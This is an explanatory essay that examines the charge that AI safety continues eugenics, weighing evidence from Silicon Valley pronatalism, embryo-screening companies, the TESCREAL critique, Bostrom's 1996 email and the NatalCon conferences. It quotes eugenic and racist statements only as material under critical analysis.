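# Silicon Valley pronatalism and embryo screening as evidence in the eugenics charge against AI safety

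## The charge and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Critics argue that it continues eugenics, the programme of improving a population's inherited traits by influencing who reproduces. Some of their evidence comes from outside AI research. Some wealthy people in Silicon Valley believe birth rates should rise, a view called pronatalism. Some of them also invest in companies that test embryos for disease risk, height or likely intelligence before parents choose one. The critics see pronatalism and embryo screening as products of a single worldview, which they also find in AI safety and in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

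Emily Merchant, a historian of science, makes the first half of this case in UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics*. She says that tech elites are taking up embryo selection and pronatalism together, and that their pronatalism is "just a vehicle for eugenic activity". The philosopher Maren Behrensen links this to longtermism in *Tech Oligarchs and the Rise of Silicon Valley Pronatalism* (2025), which attributes to longtermists the belief that humanity needs better versions of people to live alongside superintelligent AI. Behrensen grants that one can be a longtermist without being a pronatalist, and the reverse, but holds that the "tech oligarchs" are often both.

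Reduced to its steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Selecting embryos for intelligence, and encouraging births among the talented in particular, are forms of eugenics.
2. The technologists who support these things are longtermists, or hold closely related views.
3. AI safety institutions belong to the same movement as those technologists.
4. So AI safety continues eugenics.

Whether embryo selection counts as eugenics depends partly on how the word is defined, and what a given billionaire believes is a biographical question. Even if the critics are right about both, that doesn't show that any research institute has anything to do with embryos or birth rates, which their conclusion also requires.

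### The parties

The best-known critics are AI ethics researchers, above all the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their joint paper, which Gebru's institute DAIR presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the drive to build human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics. Torres had already targeted longtermism in a series of articles, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023). The charge is still current. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, welcomed a new book on AI and the legacies of eugenics as a needed corrective.

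The most visible pronatalists are Malcolm and Simone Collins, a Pennsylvania couple with a podcast and an advocacy organisation, and Elon Musk, who has at least 14 children, according to Mother Jones (2026).

Nucleus, Orchid and Herasight sell embryo screening, the genetic testing of embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before a doctor transfers one to the womb. In 44 per cent of IVF cycles, patients already have their embryos checked for extra chromosomes and for single-gene disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease. The newer product is the polygenic score, a prediction of a trait or disease risk made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Nucleus and Herasight offer such predictions for IQ. Orchid says it does not, though it screens for autism and for what it calls intellectual disabilities.

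Screening only ranks the embryos a couple already has. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia all prohibit it for reproduction, but two startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, are working towards it. Both say they want to prevent disease, not to make brilliant children. Advocates group screening and editing together as reprogenetics, the combined use of reproductive and genetic technology to influence a future child's genes.

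Two communities link these projects to AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI. Each has members who want reprogenetics. LessWrong has a post titled *How to Make Superbabies*, and on the effective altruists' forum, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* ranks the technology among the top few priorities for reducing existential risk from AI because it could make people more intelligent. Such posts show what individual members think. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* makes the broader claim that pronatalism has "strong links" to both effective altruism and longtermism. It supports this by pointing to a shared preoccupation with the trillions of people who may live in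 the future, and cites no common organisation or grant.

### AI safety institutions, AI companies and rich technologists

An AI safety institution is an organisation whose main stated work is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI companies, since their main business is building AI systems and selling access to them. They employ safety teams, whose actions are separate from those of the company or its chief executive. The third group is rich technologists, such as the investor Peter Thiel or Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who spend their own money on projects that interest them.

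News coverage tends to run these together, and the people involved make that easy to do. The Mother Jones article opens with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked at MIRI for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to make advanced AI safe. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing embryos. The article also covers Musk, reportedly a customer of Orchid, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who invested in Preventive along with his husband and Armstrong. Benson-Tilsen's career is some evidence about an AI safety institution, because he worked at one. Musk's reported use of Orchid and Altman's investment are evidence about the two men as individuals. Altman heads an AI company, but the article lists him and his husband as backers of Preventive and does not list OpenAI.

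The critics have a reason to distrust this sorting. Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres as complaining, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that talk of safety lets companies racing to build human-level AI pass themselves off as "AI safety" organisations. A definition based on stated work does rely on how organisations describe themselves, which is a real weakness in borderline cases. If labels are unreliable, evidence about conduct becomes more important, but that doesn't justify inferring MIRI's research programme from Altman's investments.

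### A short history of eugenics

The encyclopedia article *Eugenics, History of* recounts that Francis Galton, a British scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that natural selection no longer weeded out the weak, and that the most capable people married late and had few children. He coined the word "eugenics" only in 1883, from the Greek for "good in birth". He gave his fullest short statement of its aim in *Eugenics* (Galton, 1904), a lecture to the Sociological Society in London. He wanted "the useful classes in the community" to supply more than their proportional share of the next generation. The measures he proposed were mild ones, namely research into heredity, a "golden book" of thriving families, and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages. He hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion", but the lecture does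 not call for compulsory sterilisation.

The movement that took up his ideas introduced compulsion. Positive eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have children. At American state fairs in the 1920s, families competed in "Fitter Family" contests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) compares the judging to that of livestock. Negative eugenics discouraged or prevented people whom officials thought unfit from having children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and by the 1930s more than 30 US states had one, according to *Eugenics* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The states sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. One was Carrie Buck, a young woman in a Virginia institution who had borne a child after a relative raped her; the Supreme Court approved her sterilisation by eight votes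 to one. In Germany, according to NHGRI's *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, the Nazi state sterilised at least 400,000 people by force and killed at least 70,000 adults and 5,200 children in its "euthanasia" programme, as part of a campaign that culminated in the Holocaust.

Eugenics began to lose support before the war. Prominent geneticists attacked the movement's methods during the 1930s, fewer than 100 delegates came to its third and last international congress, and in 1939 the Carnegie Institution stopped funding the Eugenics Record Office, the main American research centre. After 1945 eugenics societies changed their names and moderated their aims, though some were slow to do so, and the American Eugenics Society kept its name until 1972. Some geneticists recast eugenics around individual choice, but NHGRI notes that they still accepted involuntary sterilisation for some people with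 serious hereditary conditions. Sterilisation laws remained in force after the movement had lost its respectability. Virginia repealed its statute in 1974, California in 1979 and Oregon, the last state to do so, in 1983.

By then a private form of positive eugenics had appeared. The Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank dating from 1978, sought sperm from Nobel laureates, most of whom declined. Meanwhile, philosophers were developing a defence of parental selection that became known in the 1990s as liberal eugenics. It holds that parents may choose their children's genetic traits freely, without state direction or coercion. Nicholas Agar set out the position in a 1998 article. In its Spanish translation, *Eugenesia liberal* (2012), he distinguishes the new eugenics by the neutrality of the state. Authoritarian eugenics tried to fit citizens to a single model, whereas a liberal state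 lets parents follow their own values.

The argument starts from the fact that parents may already try to raise a child's intelligence through diet and schooling. Genes and environment shape traits together, so anyone who permits environmental influence but forbids genetic influence must justify the difference. Liberals in this tradition also doubt that the line between treating disease and enhancing normal traits matters much morally, since past societies counted homosexuality and left-handedness as diseases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders add that the intended beneficiary is now the child or the family rather than the state, and that the science is better.

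Agar noted that almost everyone wants some limit on what parents may select, but that a limit such as "only to improve quality of life" may indirectly impose society's dominant values. The new eugenics would then no longer differ from the old. He proposed constraining parents' choices by the life plans the future person might have. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, uses similar language when he tells Mother Jones that there is "no universal ideal" and that the choice belongs to parents. When Merchant calls embryo selection eugenic, she is applying the word to a practice without state coercion. Whether that usage is fair is disputed in a separate literature.

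### Ordinary and selective pronatalism

Pronatalism does not by itself imply a view about whose births matter. Women in many rich countries have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the rate needed to keep a population stable without immigration, and governments worry about who will do the work and pay for pensions. They usually respond with cash payments, tax breaks, parental leave and cheaper childcare. Hungary, Sweden and Singapore have all tried versions of these policies. A child benefit paid to every family does not favour clever parents over others.

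Supporters of selective pronatalism especially want more children from people they think are talented or intelligent. "Defending Eugenics", a 2018 paper by Jonathan Anomaly, now communications director at Herasight, calls the demographics of Western countries "troubling" because people with higher IQs and incomes have relatively few children. Malcolm Collins told an undercover investigator that "we do target the elites", according to an investigation by the campaign group Hope Not Hate cited in Mom Left's *Meet the IQ Test Tube Babies*. These views clearly resemble those in Galton's lecture. He also thought that high civilisation limited the fertility of the upper classes, and he wanted the useful to have more than their share of children.

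Coercion is a separate question from selection. Behrensen divides pronatalists into liberals, who make having children more attractive, and illiberals, who treat it as a duty and use obligations and prohibitions. France after the First World War was illiberal: it banned contraceptives and abortion because German women were having more children than French women. The aim was more births, and France did not sort parents by intelligence. Anomaly's complaint does sort parents by intelligence, but it need not involve any ban. Behrensen calls the Silicon Valley strain "decidedly illiberal", but much of the evidence is that technologists have allied themselves with nationalists and religious conservatives who want to restrict abortion. That is weaker evidence than a record of the technologists asking for such laws themselves.

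Some pronatalists, such as Quiverfull Christians, who have large families for religious reasons, reject IVF and genetic engineering. A couple who screen their embryos for a heart condition may have no opinion about the birth rate. Evidence that someone supports pronatalism is therefore not by itself evidence that they support embryo screening, or vice versa.

### Five kinds of overlap

An overlap is a documented link between an AI safety institution and a pronatalist or embryo-technology project. There are five kinds of link, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove. The Marlow Institute, an AI safety institution, and Fenwick, an embryo-screening company, are hypothetical examples.

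| Kind of overlap | Invented example | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shared argument | A Marlow researcher and Fenwick's founder each publish an essay saying that only cleverer people can make AI safe. | Two people reason alike. They may never have met. |
| Shared person | A member of Marlow's staff also advises Fenwick. | One individual supports both. |
| Shared funder | A billionaire gives money to Marlow and buys shares in Fenwick. | A third party thought both worth paying for. |
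| Shared venue | Marlow and Fenwick hold events at the same conference centre. | Their staff had a chance to meet. |
| Joint programme | Marlow and Fenwick pay for a fellowship on raising human intelligence to reduce AI risk. | Both organisations decided to pursue a common aim. |

A joint programme is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared funder, because somebody at Marlow had to agree to the programme, whereas Marlow may not know what else its donor buys. A shared funder is in turn stronger evidence than a shared venue, since a donor has usually formed some judgement of the work, while a conference centre may take any booking. But that judgement is the donor's, not Marlow's. If the billionaire gives to Marlow out of fear of AI and buys Fenwick's shares for profit, the two payments have little in common except their source, though a letter giving one purpose for both would connect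 them more closely.

Shared people and shared arguments have no fixed place in this order. A director who sets Marlow's research agenda and sits on Fenwick's board is much stronger evidence than a junior researcher who left years ago. If an argument from one person's essay also appeared in Marlow's official research plan, it would commit the institute and not just the essay's author. That plan might be the most informative document on whether AI safety inherits eugenic ideas, with no grant or conference needed. Even a joint programme's weight as evidence depends on its subject. If Marlow helped Fenwick protect its customers' data from hackers, that would not be evidence of any view about who ought to have children.

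Benson-Tilsen's case combines two links. He is a shared person, because he used to work at MIRI, and he argues in his own name from AI risk to genetic enhancement. Neither link shows that MIRI supports his project. Thiel is a shared funder with ties to three organisations. Mother Jones describes MIRI as Thiel-funded, and reports that his venture firm led an early investment round in Nucleus and that a fellowship he funded gave Orchid's founder her start.

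## How critics tied pronatalism and embryo screening to AI safety

The argument began in 2022, when Émile Torres, who had identified as a longtermist until about 2019, came across a racist email that Nick Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. Bostrom later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his work on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) helped launch longtermism. Pronatalists and embryo companies entered the argument separately, mostly through journalists and bioethicists.

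### The texts in order

Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in the online magazine Truthdig on 23 January 2023. Much of the essay's evidence consists of remarks about race, IQ and disability by people whom longtermists admire, but some concerns reproduction. Torres cites a 2014 paper in which Bostrom considered selecting embryos for intelligence, growing new embryos from their stem cells and repeating the process ten times, for a gain of up to 130 IQ points. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had suggested that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability could keep technology advancing if the population shrank. Torres also remarks in passing that underpopulation is "one of Musk's big worries". Torres does not name any embryo company or pronatalist organisation in the essay.

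In June 2023 Torres gave the target a name. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* explains TESCREAL, which stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings radically through technology;
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement;
- singularitarianism, which expects self-improving AI to bring an abrupt break in history;
- cosmism, which hopes that posthuman minds will spread through the universe and remake it;
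- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and classes it as liberal eugenics. AI safety comes up near the end of the account, as a field that longtermists "pioneered" because a safe superintelligence would allow trillions of future people to exist. Most of the essay is instead about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability or better in all domains.

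Gebru had the same target. At a Truthdig event later that year, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that the "eugenics angle" had drawn her to the joint paper, and that she was surprised to find the link "direct". Her example was Ben Goertzel, an editor of the first book on AGI, who wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Goertzel builds AI, so his ambitions are poor evidence about people who fear what he is building. At the same event, Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics. The first was meant to change which people had children. The second, which followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s, was meant to redesign individuals. In these terms, selective pronatalism is a first-wave method and embryo editing is a second-wave one.

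The joint paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, traces the pursuit of AGI to eugenics and attributes AI systems that harm marginalised groups to attitudes that survive from the old movement. The abstract doesn't mention pronatalism or embryo companies. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which cites the paper section by section, doesn't include them in its list of payments either; the recipients are AI companies and AI safety organisations. The present-day harms in the guide are also those of the AI industry, such as paying Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The paper may still mention birth rates or embryo testing, since a summary can leave out a passing remark, but these summaries show that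 its main argument needs neither. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry, Torres again uses the thesis to explain why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build AGI.

Other writers had made the connection to reproductive technology before First Monday published the paper. The Center for Genetics and Society, a bioethics group that campaigns on reproductive genetics, responded to the news about Bostrom's email with *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, which describes effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism as overlapping movements with "strong links to eugenics". (Lab-made gametes are eggs or sperm grown from other cells, such as skin cells.) In the same year, Amnesty International's *Eugénistes et fiers de l’être* (2023) carried a reporter's account of contacting the pronatalists Malcolm and Simone Collins after she discovered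 Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company whose first investors included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Behrensen's 2025 article later added a philosophical link to longtermism.

Bioethics writing since then has concentrated on practice. The Center for Genetics and Society's September 2025 newsletter, *Postmodern eugenics*, featured an essay in which Pete Shanks grants that companies selling polygenic prediction would "almost certainly disavow" any commitment to racial hierarchy, but thinks they carry early eugenics forward when they market embryo selection as a good investment for families and the nation. His argument does not depend on anyone's concern about AI. An essay from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, which Genetic Literacy Project reposted in February 2026, describes pronatalists as wanting more children but "not just any kind of children". It then discusses Musk,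 Altman and Armstrong and their interest in the "best" babies. The wording presents all pronatalism as selective, and the only link to AI is that two of the three men work in the field.

Abby Vesoulis's April 2026 investigation in Mother Jones had a better example in Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on both AI safety and embryo editing. Vesoulis attributes the investors' interest in both AI and genetic optimisation to transhumanism. She quotes Alexander Thomas, who has written a book on the subject and sees "the rejection of limitation" as the common theme. In her account, billionaires are building a machine that might destroy humanity while paying for children who might save it. Her theory concerns investors' motives and doesn't extend to the researchers at MIRI.

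### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London when he wrote to the Extropians' mailing list about how bluntly people should speak. As Torres reproduces the email, he gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of a sentence that he liked and thought true. He said that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly, but thought it "probable" that they had a lower average IQ than mankind in general. He said most people would hear his sentence as an expression of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He was disowning the view expressed with the slur, but the claim about intelligence was his own. He concluded that such talk might be "less effective" with people outside the list. Some members of the list objected. The passage does not discuss AI, embryos or birth rates.

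The text that does concern birth rates is a short entry in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists many ways humanity might perish or fall short of its potential. The entry is about "dysgenic" pressures, the opposite of eugenic ones, which cause inherited traits to decline. Bostrom wrote that advanced society might depend on a sufficient fraction of "intellectually talented individuals", and that there seemed to be "a negative correlation in some places between intellectual achievement and fertility". If this went on for long enough, he wrote, we might become "a less brainy but more fertile species", which he called *homo philoprogenitus*, lover of many offspring.

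Torres's quotation ends there, but Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had actually risen sharply over the previous century. He adds that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose to give their children greater intellectual capacity, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant.

The lines Torres left out help both sides. They show that Bostrom thought the danger remote, and they make it hard to read the entry as a plea for more births among the talented. But the remedy he had in mind, parents choosing a cleverer child, is closer to the service that Nucleus and Herasight now sell than anything Torres quoted. The forum post *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of selective quotation from other longtermist work, but in this case the omitted lines included evidence useful to Torres.

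The 2002 entry doesn't mention race. Torres infers a racial meaning from the words "in some places", on the grounds that white people had relatively low fertility at the time. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and his long-time collaborator Anders Sandberg gives this inference more support. They repeated the claim that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compares the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite Americans. Citing that paper for one correlation doesn't commit them to the rest of it, but it was an odd choice for Bostrom, who says he has no particular interest in the question of race and intelligence.

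Bostrom posted his apology for the 1996 email on 9 January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, he wrote "I completely repudiate this disgusting email", denied that it represented his views "then or now", and said that he had also apologised almost immediately in 1996. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he wrote that this was not his area of expertise and that he would leave it to others. Torres concluded that he still held the original view. One reaction on the effective altruists' forum, in *Nick Bostrom’s Apology for an Old Email*, was that the letter read as though he might still believe it "to some degree". Oxford University investigated and stated in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere, according to the findings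 that Bostrom (2023) added to the apology. The disagreement is over whether "I completely repudiate" covers the email's factual claim as well as the slur, which Bostrom did not make clear.

### The argument step by step

Put together from all these texts, the charge has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Common ancestry.** Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and AI safety grew out of movements that descend from it. (Historical)
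2. **Shared valuing of intelligence.** Like the old eugenicists, people in these movements rank human beings by inherited intelligence and worry when the less intelligent have more children. (Empirical)
3. **Shared people and money.** The same individuals and donors turn up in several of the movements, including AI safety. (Empirical)
4. **Present-day practice.** People in this network select embryos for intelligence and encourage births among the talented, and both are eugenic. (Empirical as to what they do, definitional as to whether it is eugenics)
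5. **Continuity.** AI safety therefore continues eugenics. (Definitional in part, since the conclusion depends on what counts as continuing a movement)

Torres's essays focus mainly on intellectual ancestry, intelligence and personal connections. Most of the evidence about practice comes from the bioethicists and Mother Jones. Readers can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and the replies dispute different parts of the case.

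#### Ancestry

The historical premise is fairly sound. Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, promoted transhumanism in the 1950s as the idea that the human species could "transcend itself". Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropian movement of the 1990s, and in 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI. Huxley's idea is therefore historically connected to an AI safety institution, though the two are several decades apart and involved different people.

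James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked critics' use of such links. Writing in 2023 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, they called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. As transhumanists they were defending their own side, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it, because a critic who can move freely from one person or idea to the next can connect almost any two views.

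"Conspiracy theory" is nonetheless too strong if it means that Torres and Gebru allege a secret plan, because they rely on published writings, known donations and public careers. Torres compares the movements to suburban towns that have sprawled into one another until their borders are unclear, which can happen without a conspiracy. The complaint about method has more force in particular cases. For instance, Globaia's guide lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, under Musk's company xAI. The money actually went to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises xAI.

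Transhumanists also say they have broken with past eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of it by Bostrom, condemned the coercion of the old programmes and rejected their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres replies in *A Short History of Eugenics* that every revival of eugenics has promised to be unlike the last. That is a good reason to check what people do instead of taking their word for it, but it doesn't help predict what the check will find.

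#### Intelligence

Torres cites a document from inside effective altruism. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scheme for scoring members of the community. According to her account, as quoted by Globaia, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because points "could only be earned above an IQ of 120". Torres adds that members could gain points for working on AGI safety and lose them for working on global poverty. The scheme is ugly, and it ties the valuing of IQ to AI safety more closely than any remark by Musk does. But it was for deciding whom to cultivate as a colleague. Universities and law firms also prefer clever people, which doesn't mean they want everyone else to have fewer children. To support the comparison with eugenics, the critics need evidence of a preference about births.

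The closest thing to selective pronatalism from the founder of an AI safety institution is Yudkowsky's 2012 answer to somebody who asked how he would design a eugenics programme and told him to "be creative". He listed ten steps, starting with buying textbooks on animal breeding. The state would tax or reward parents according to their child's likely value to society, and those likely to have a valuable child would get a large cash bonus and free childcare so that they could have more. As a policy, this would be a very pure form of selective pronatalism. Torres acknowledges that it was "a fictional exercise" and cites it to show how comfortable the community is with the subject. It does show that, but it is much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky, let alone MIRI, wanted any such policy. Torres also quotes a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky pointed out that the fall in Norwegian IQ scores occurred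 within families, so "dysgenic reproduction" could not be the cause.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time and then ignore their conclusions. Brennan mainly had other thought experiments in mind, such as whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and "there, of course, comes the danger". On this view, Yudkowsky's ten steps would become alarming if people around him tried to carry out a version of them. Torres doesn't report that anyone did.

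#### People and money

Brennan mainly objects to grouping such different views together. Torres and Gebru put Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen under one label, but Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop indefinitely because nobody knows how to build AGI that won't kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan agrees that the two men share assumptions that would startle an outsider, such as that human minds are nothing special and that our descendants should spread across the stars, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats sharing a belief in elections. The assumptions behind a debate don't show what everyone in it believes. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

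Torres argues in the June 2023 essay that doomers and accelerationists disagree about how likely AGI is to kill us but agree about the utopia it could bring if it doesn't. Gebru defends using a single label by saying that these people "all go to the same conferences" and belong to one another's movements. Torres also accepts that not every longtermist holds the offensive views, but considers it more important that some of the most influential members express or tolerate them.

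That last answer is reasonable, but the June essay's two definitions of a TESCREAList undermine it. The essay first describes one as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", then later extends the term to "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". A programmer who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities fits the second definition but may endorse almost none of the bundle. Critics who count her as a member under the looser definition and then assume she holds the beliefs in the stricter one would attribute to her a wish to colonise space that she may not have. Most people who work at AI safety institutions probably have links to two of the seven movements, so whether they count as TESCREALists depends on which definition critics use.

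#### Practice

Brennan also complains that Torres hasn't caught these people doing anything extreme. Brennan's list of the actions Torres objects to includes raising funds, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, which every social movement does. This was a strong reply to the essays of 2023. It is weaker against the version of the argument that includes embryo companies, since customers already pay to select embryos by predicted IQ.

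Torres and Gebru can also answer without citing embryo screening, because the harmful practice in their paper is building AGI. They think it exploits workers and concentrates power, and that people excuse it by talking about saving humanity. This may be a sound criticism of the AI industry, but it leaves the link to eugenics resting on intellectual ancestry and attitudes, because underpaying data labellers, however wrong, is not a way of improving a population's inherited traits. The resemblance to eugenics is much easier to see in selective pronatalism and embryo selection, but most of the people who practise them are not AI safety researchers.

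### Musk, the Collinses and AI safety researchers

Musk is the most tempting person to cite as a link between the two groups. He has funded both, including a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. He called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" and shared a paper by Bostrom with the comment that it was likely the most important ever written. He also thinks clever people should have more children.

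But Musk's views on births are evidence about AI safety researchers only if something connects the two. The donation might do so if he had given the money to promote those views, or if the institute had adopted them, but Torres doesn't claim either. Musk is an unreliable guide even to what AI safety researchers think about AI. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, then started his own AI company within months.

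Mother Jones lists Andreessen among the backers of genetic optimisation, along with Thiel, Altman, Armstrong and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Yet Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the AI safety movement, and for a time he called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. If a rich man's investment in embryo technology is evidence of what his allies on AI believe, then Andreessen's allies, the accelerationists, are eugenicists too, and the evidence gives no reason to single out AI safety. Torres and Gebru would accept this result, since they put both camps in the TESCREAL bundle, but critics who bring the charge against AI safety in particular can't. Buterin is a better example for those critics, because he has paid for embryo technology and, Torres reports, largely funded the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI.

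The Collinses raise a different issue because they use an argument that came from AI safety. Malcolm Collins told Vesoulis that AI will kill us all unless human cognitive ability improves significantly. The couple were early investors in Bootstrap Bio, a now defunct company that hoped to edit embryos. Its founders had written that everyone's life depends on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" can control the machines. These people did take up an argument from AI safety, but that is evidence about them rather than about the researchers who made it. The Collinses' use of AI risk shows that the idea can serve selective pronatalism, and a researcher who spreads the idea may have reason to worry about that, but it doesn't show whether the researcher wants anyone to have more children.

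Critics can point directly to people who have worked on AI risk, so they don't need Musk or the Collinses to make the connection. Bostrom led a research institute and wrote about embryo selection. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, where Benson-Tilsen used to work. All three wrote or acted as individuals, but Torres would extend the evidence to the wider movement, arguing that its most influential members set its direction. If an institute publishes a research agenda, one can check this claim by looking for heredity or birth rates in the agenda.

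## The Natal Conference and the best-known advocates of higher birth rates

The Natal Conference, or NatalCon, is a meeting of American pronatalists held in Austin, Texas, in December 2023 and March 2025. Gebru defended the TESCREAL label by saying that the people it covers "all go to the same conferences". NatalCon is a good test of that claim because journalists and attendees have published many of the speakers' names, and people from embryo-screening companies attended.

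### Origins and aims

Kevin Dolan, a conservative with at least six children, organised both meetings. Bingamon and Thompson (2023) report in *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town* that he lost his job as a data scientist in 2021 after he was exposed as the man behind an anonymous Twitter account that often called for keeping immigrants out. A few months before the first conference, he shared a video suggesting that black Americans move "back to Africa" and commented that this was probably the closest thing to "a practicable solution to the race problem in America".

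There are two accounts of how Dolan came to the subject. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The women who think the world needs more babies* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, he had the idea after watching a Tucker Carlson documentary about falling testosterone levels. EXIT Podcast's *Natalism Conference 2023*, an episode of Dolan's own show, credits his friend Drew Gorham, who runs innovation workshops for the US Department of Defense. Gorham recalled assuming that the world faced overpopulation until Elon Musk started talking about the opposite problem. Dolan and Gorham went on to discuss pensions, the cost of piping water to half-empty cities, and the possible disappearance of Italian, Korean and Japanese ways of life. Both accounts could be true, and the conference does not grow out of longtermism or a concern about AI in either of them.

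According to the conference website, by 2100 nearly every country will have a shrinking population and "thousands of unique cultures and populations will be snuffed out". The site also said the conference had no political or ideological goal other than "a world in which our children can have ..." (quoted in Wilson, 2023, *Revealed*). Dolan favours fairly conventional reforms. He told Catholic News Agency that cash payments would probably do less than removing obstacles such as welfare rules that penalise two-parent homes (*Catholic perspectives set to weigh in at upcoming natalism conference*).

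The organisers also promised "the brightest minds in the world". Ms. Magazine's *‘Babies Are Good. More Babies Are Better’* (2023) treats that phrase as a lean towards eugenics, which is a stretch, since the organisers of a conference on any subject might say the same of their speakers. Dolan, however, addressed eugenics openly. In June 2023 he said on the Jolly Heretic podcast that the pronatalist and eugenic positions are "very much not in opposition; they're very much aligned". The podcast's host, Edward Dutton, was to speak at the first conference.

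That remark is better evidence about the conference than anything in a speaker's past, because Dolan chose the speakers and was promoting the event when he made it. His words could refer to parents choosing among their own embryos or to something much closer to the old eugenics programme. The remark also doesn't establish the views of everyone who attended, some of whom wanted a bigger child tax credit.

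### The meetings of 2023 and 2025

In 2023 a ticket for the Friday speeches and party cost $500. For $1,000, guests could also join the speakers in private workshops on Saturday, after what the organisers called "some light vetting". By 2025 the standard price was $1,000, and The Barbed Wire's *Secretive Natalism Conference in Austin Offered Matchmaking for Lonely Eugenicists* (2025) reports that a full-weekend pass could cost up to $10,000. NPR reporter Lisa Hagen told Mosley (2025), in *What's behind the pronatalist movement to boost the birth rate*, that about 200 people attended that year, twice as many as the first time, and estimated that 95 per cent of the audience were men. The organisers said four female speakers had withdrawn because they were pregnant or had a sick child at home.

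The second conference opened with a Friday dinner at a museum of Texas history. The economist Bryan Caplan, who spoke the next day, thought the four opening speakers were "embarrassingly bad". In *Reflections on Natal-Con* (Caplan, 2025), he recalls that the classicist Alex Petkas lectured on Spartan mating customs and that Jack Posobiec, a right-wing influencer, barely mentioned fertility. But Steve Turley, a commentator, defended a pronatalist policy of giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children. On Saturday, Caplan debated Dan Hess, who runs a project named More Births, on whether housing affects birth rates, while the economist Robin Hanson moderated with a chess clock. In another session, a mostly male audience advised two single women on why they were still single. The conference also held a mixer for unmarried guests, and the organisers had promised that ministers would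 be on hand for anyone who decided "to take the leap".

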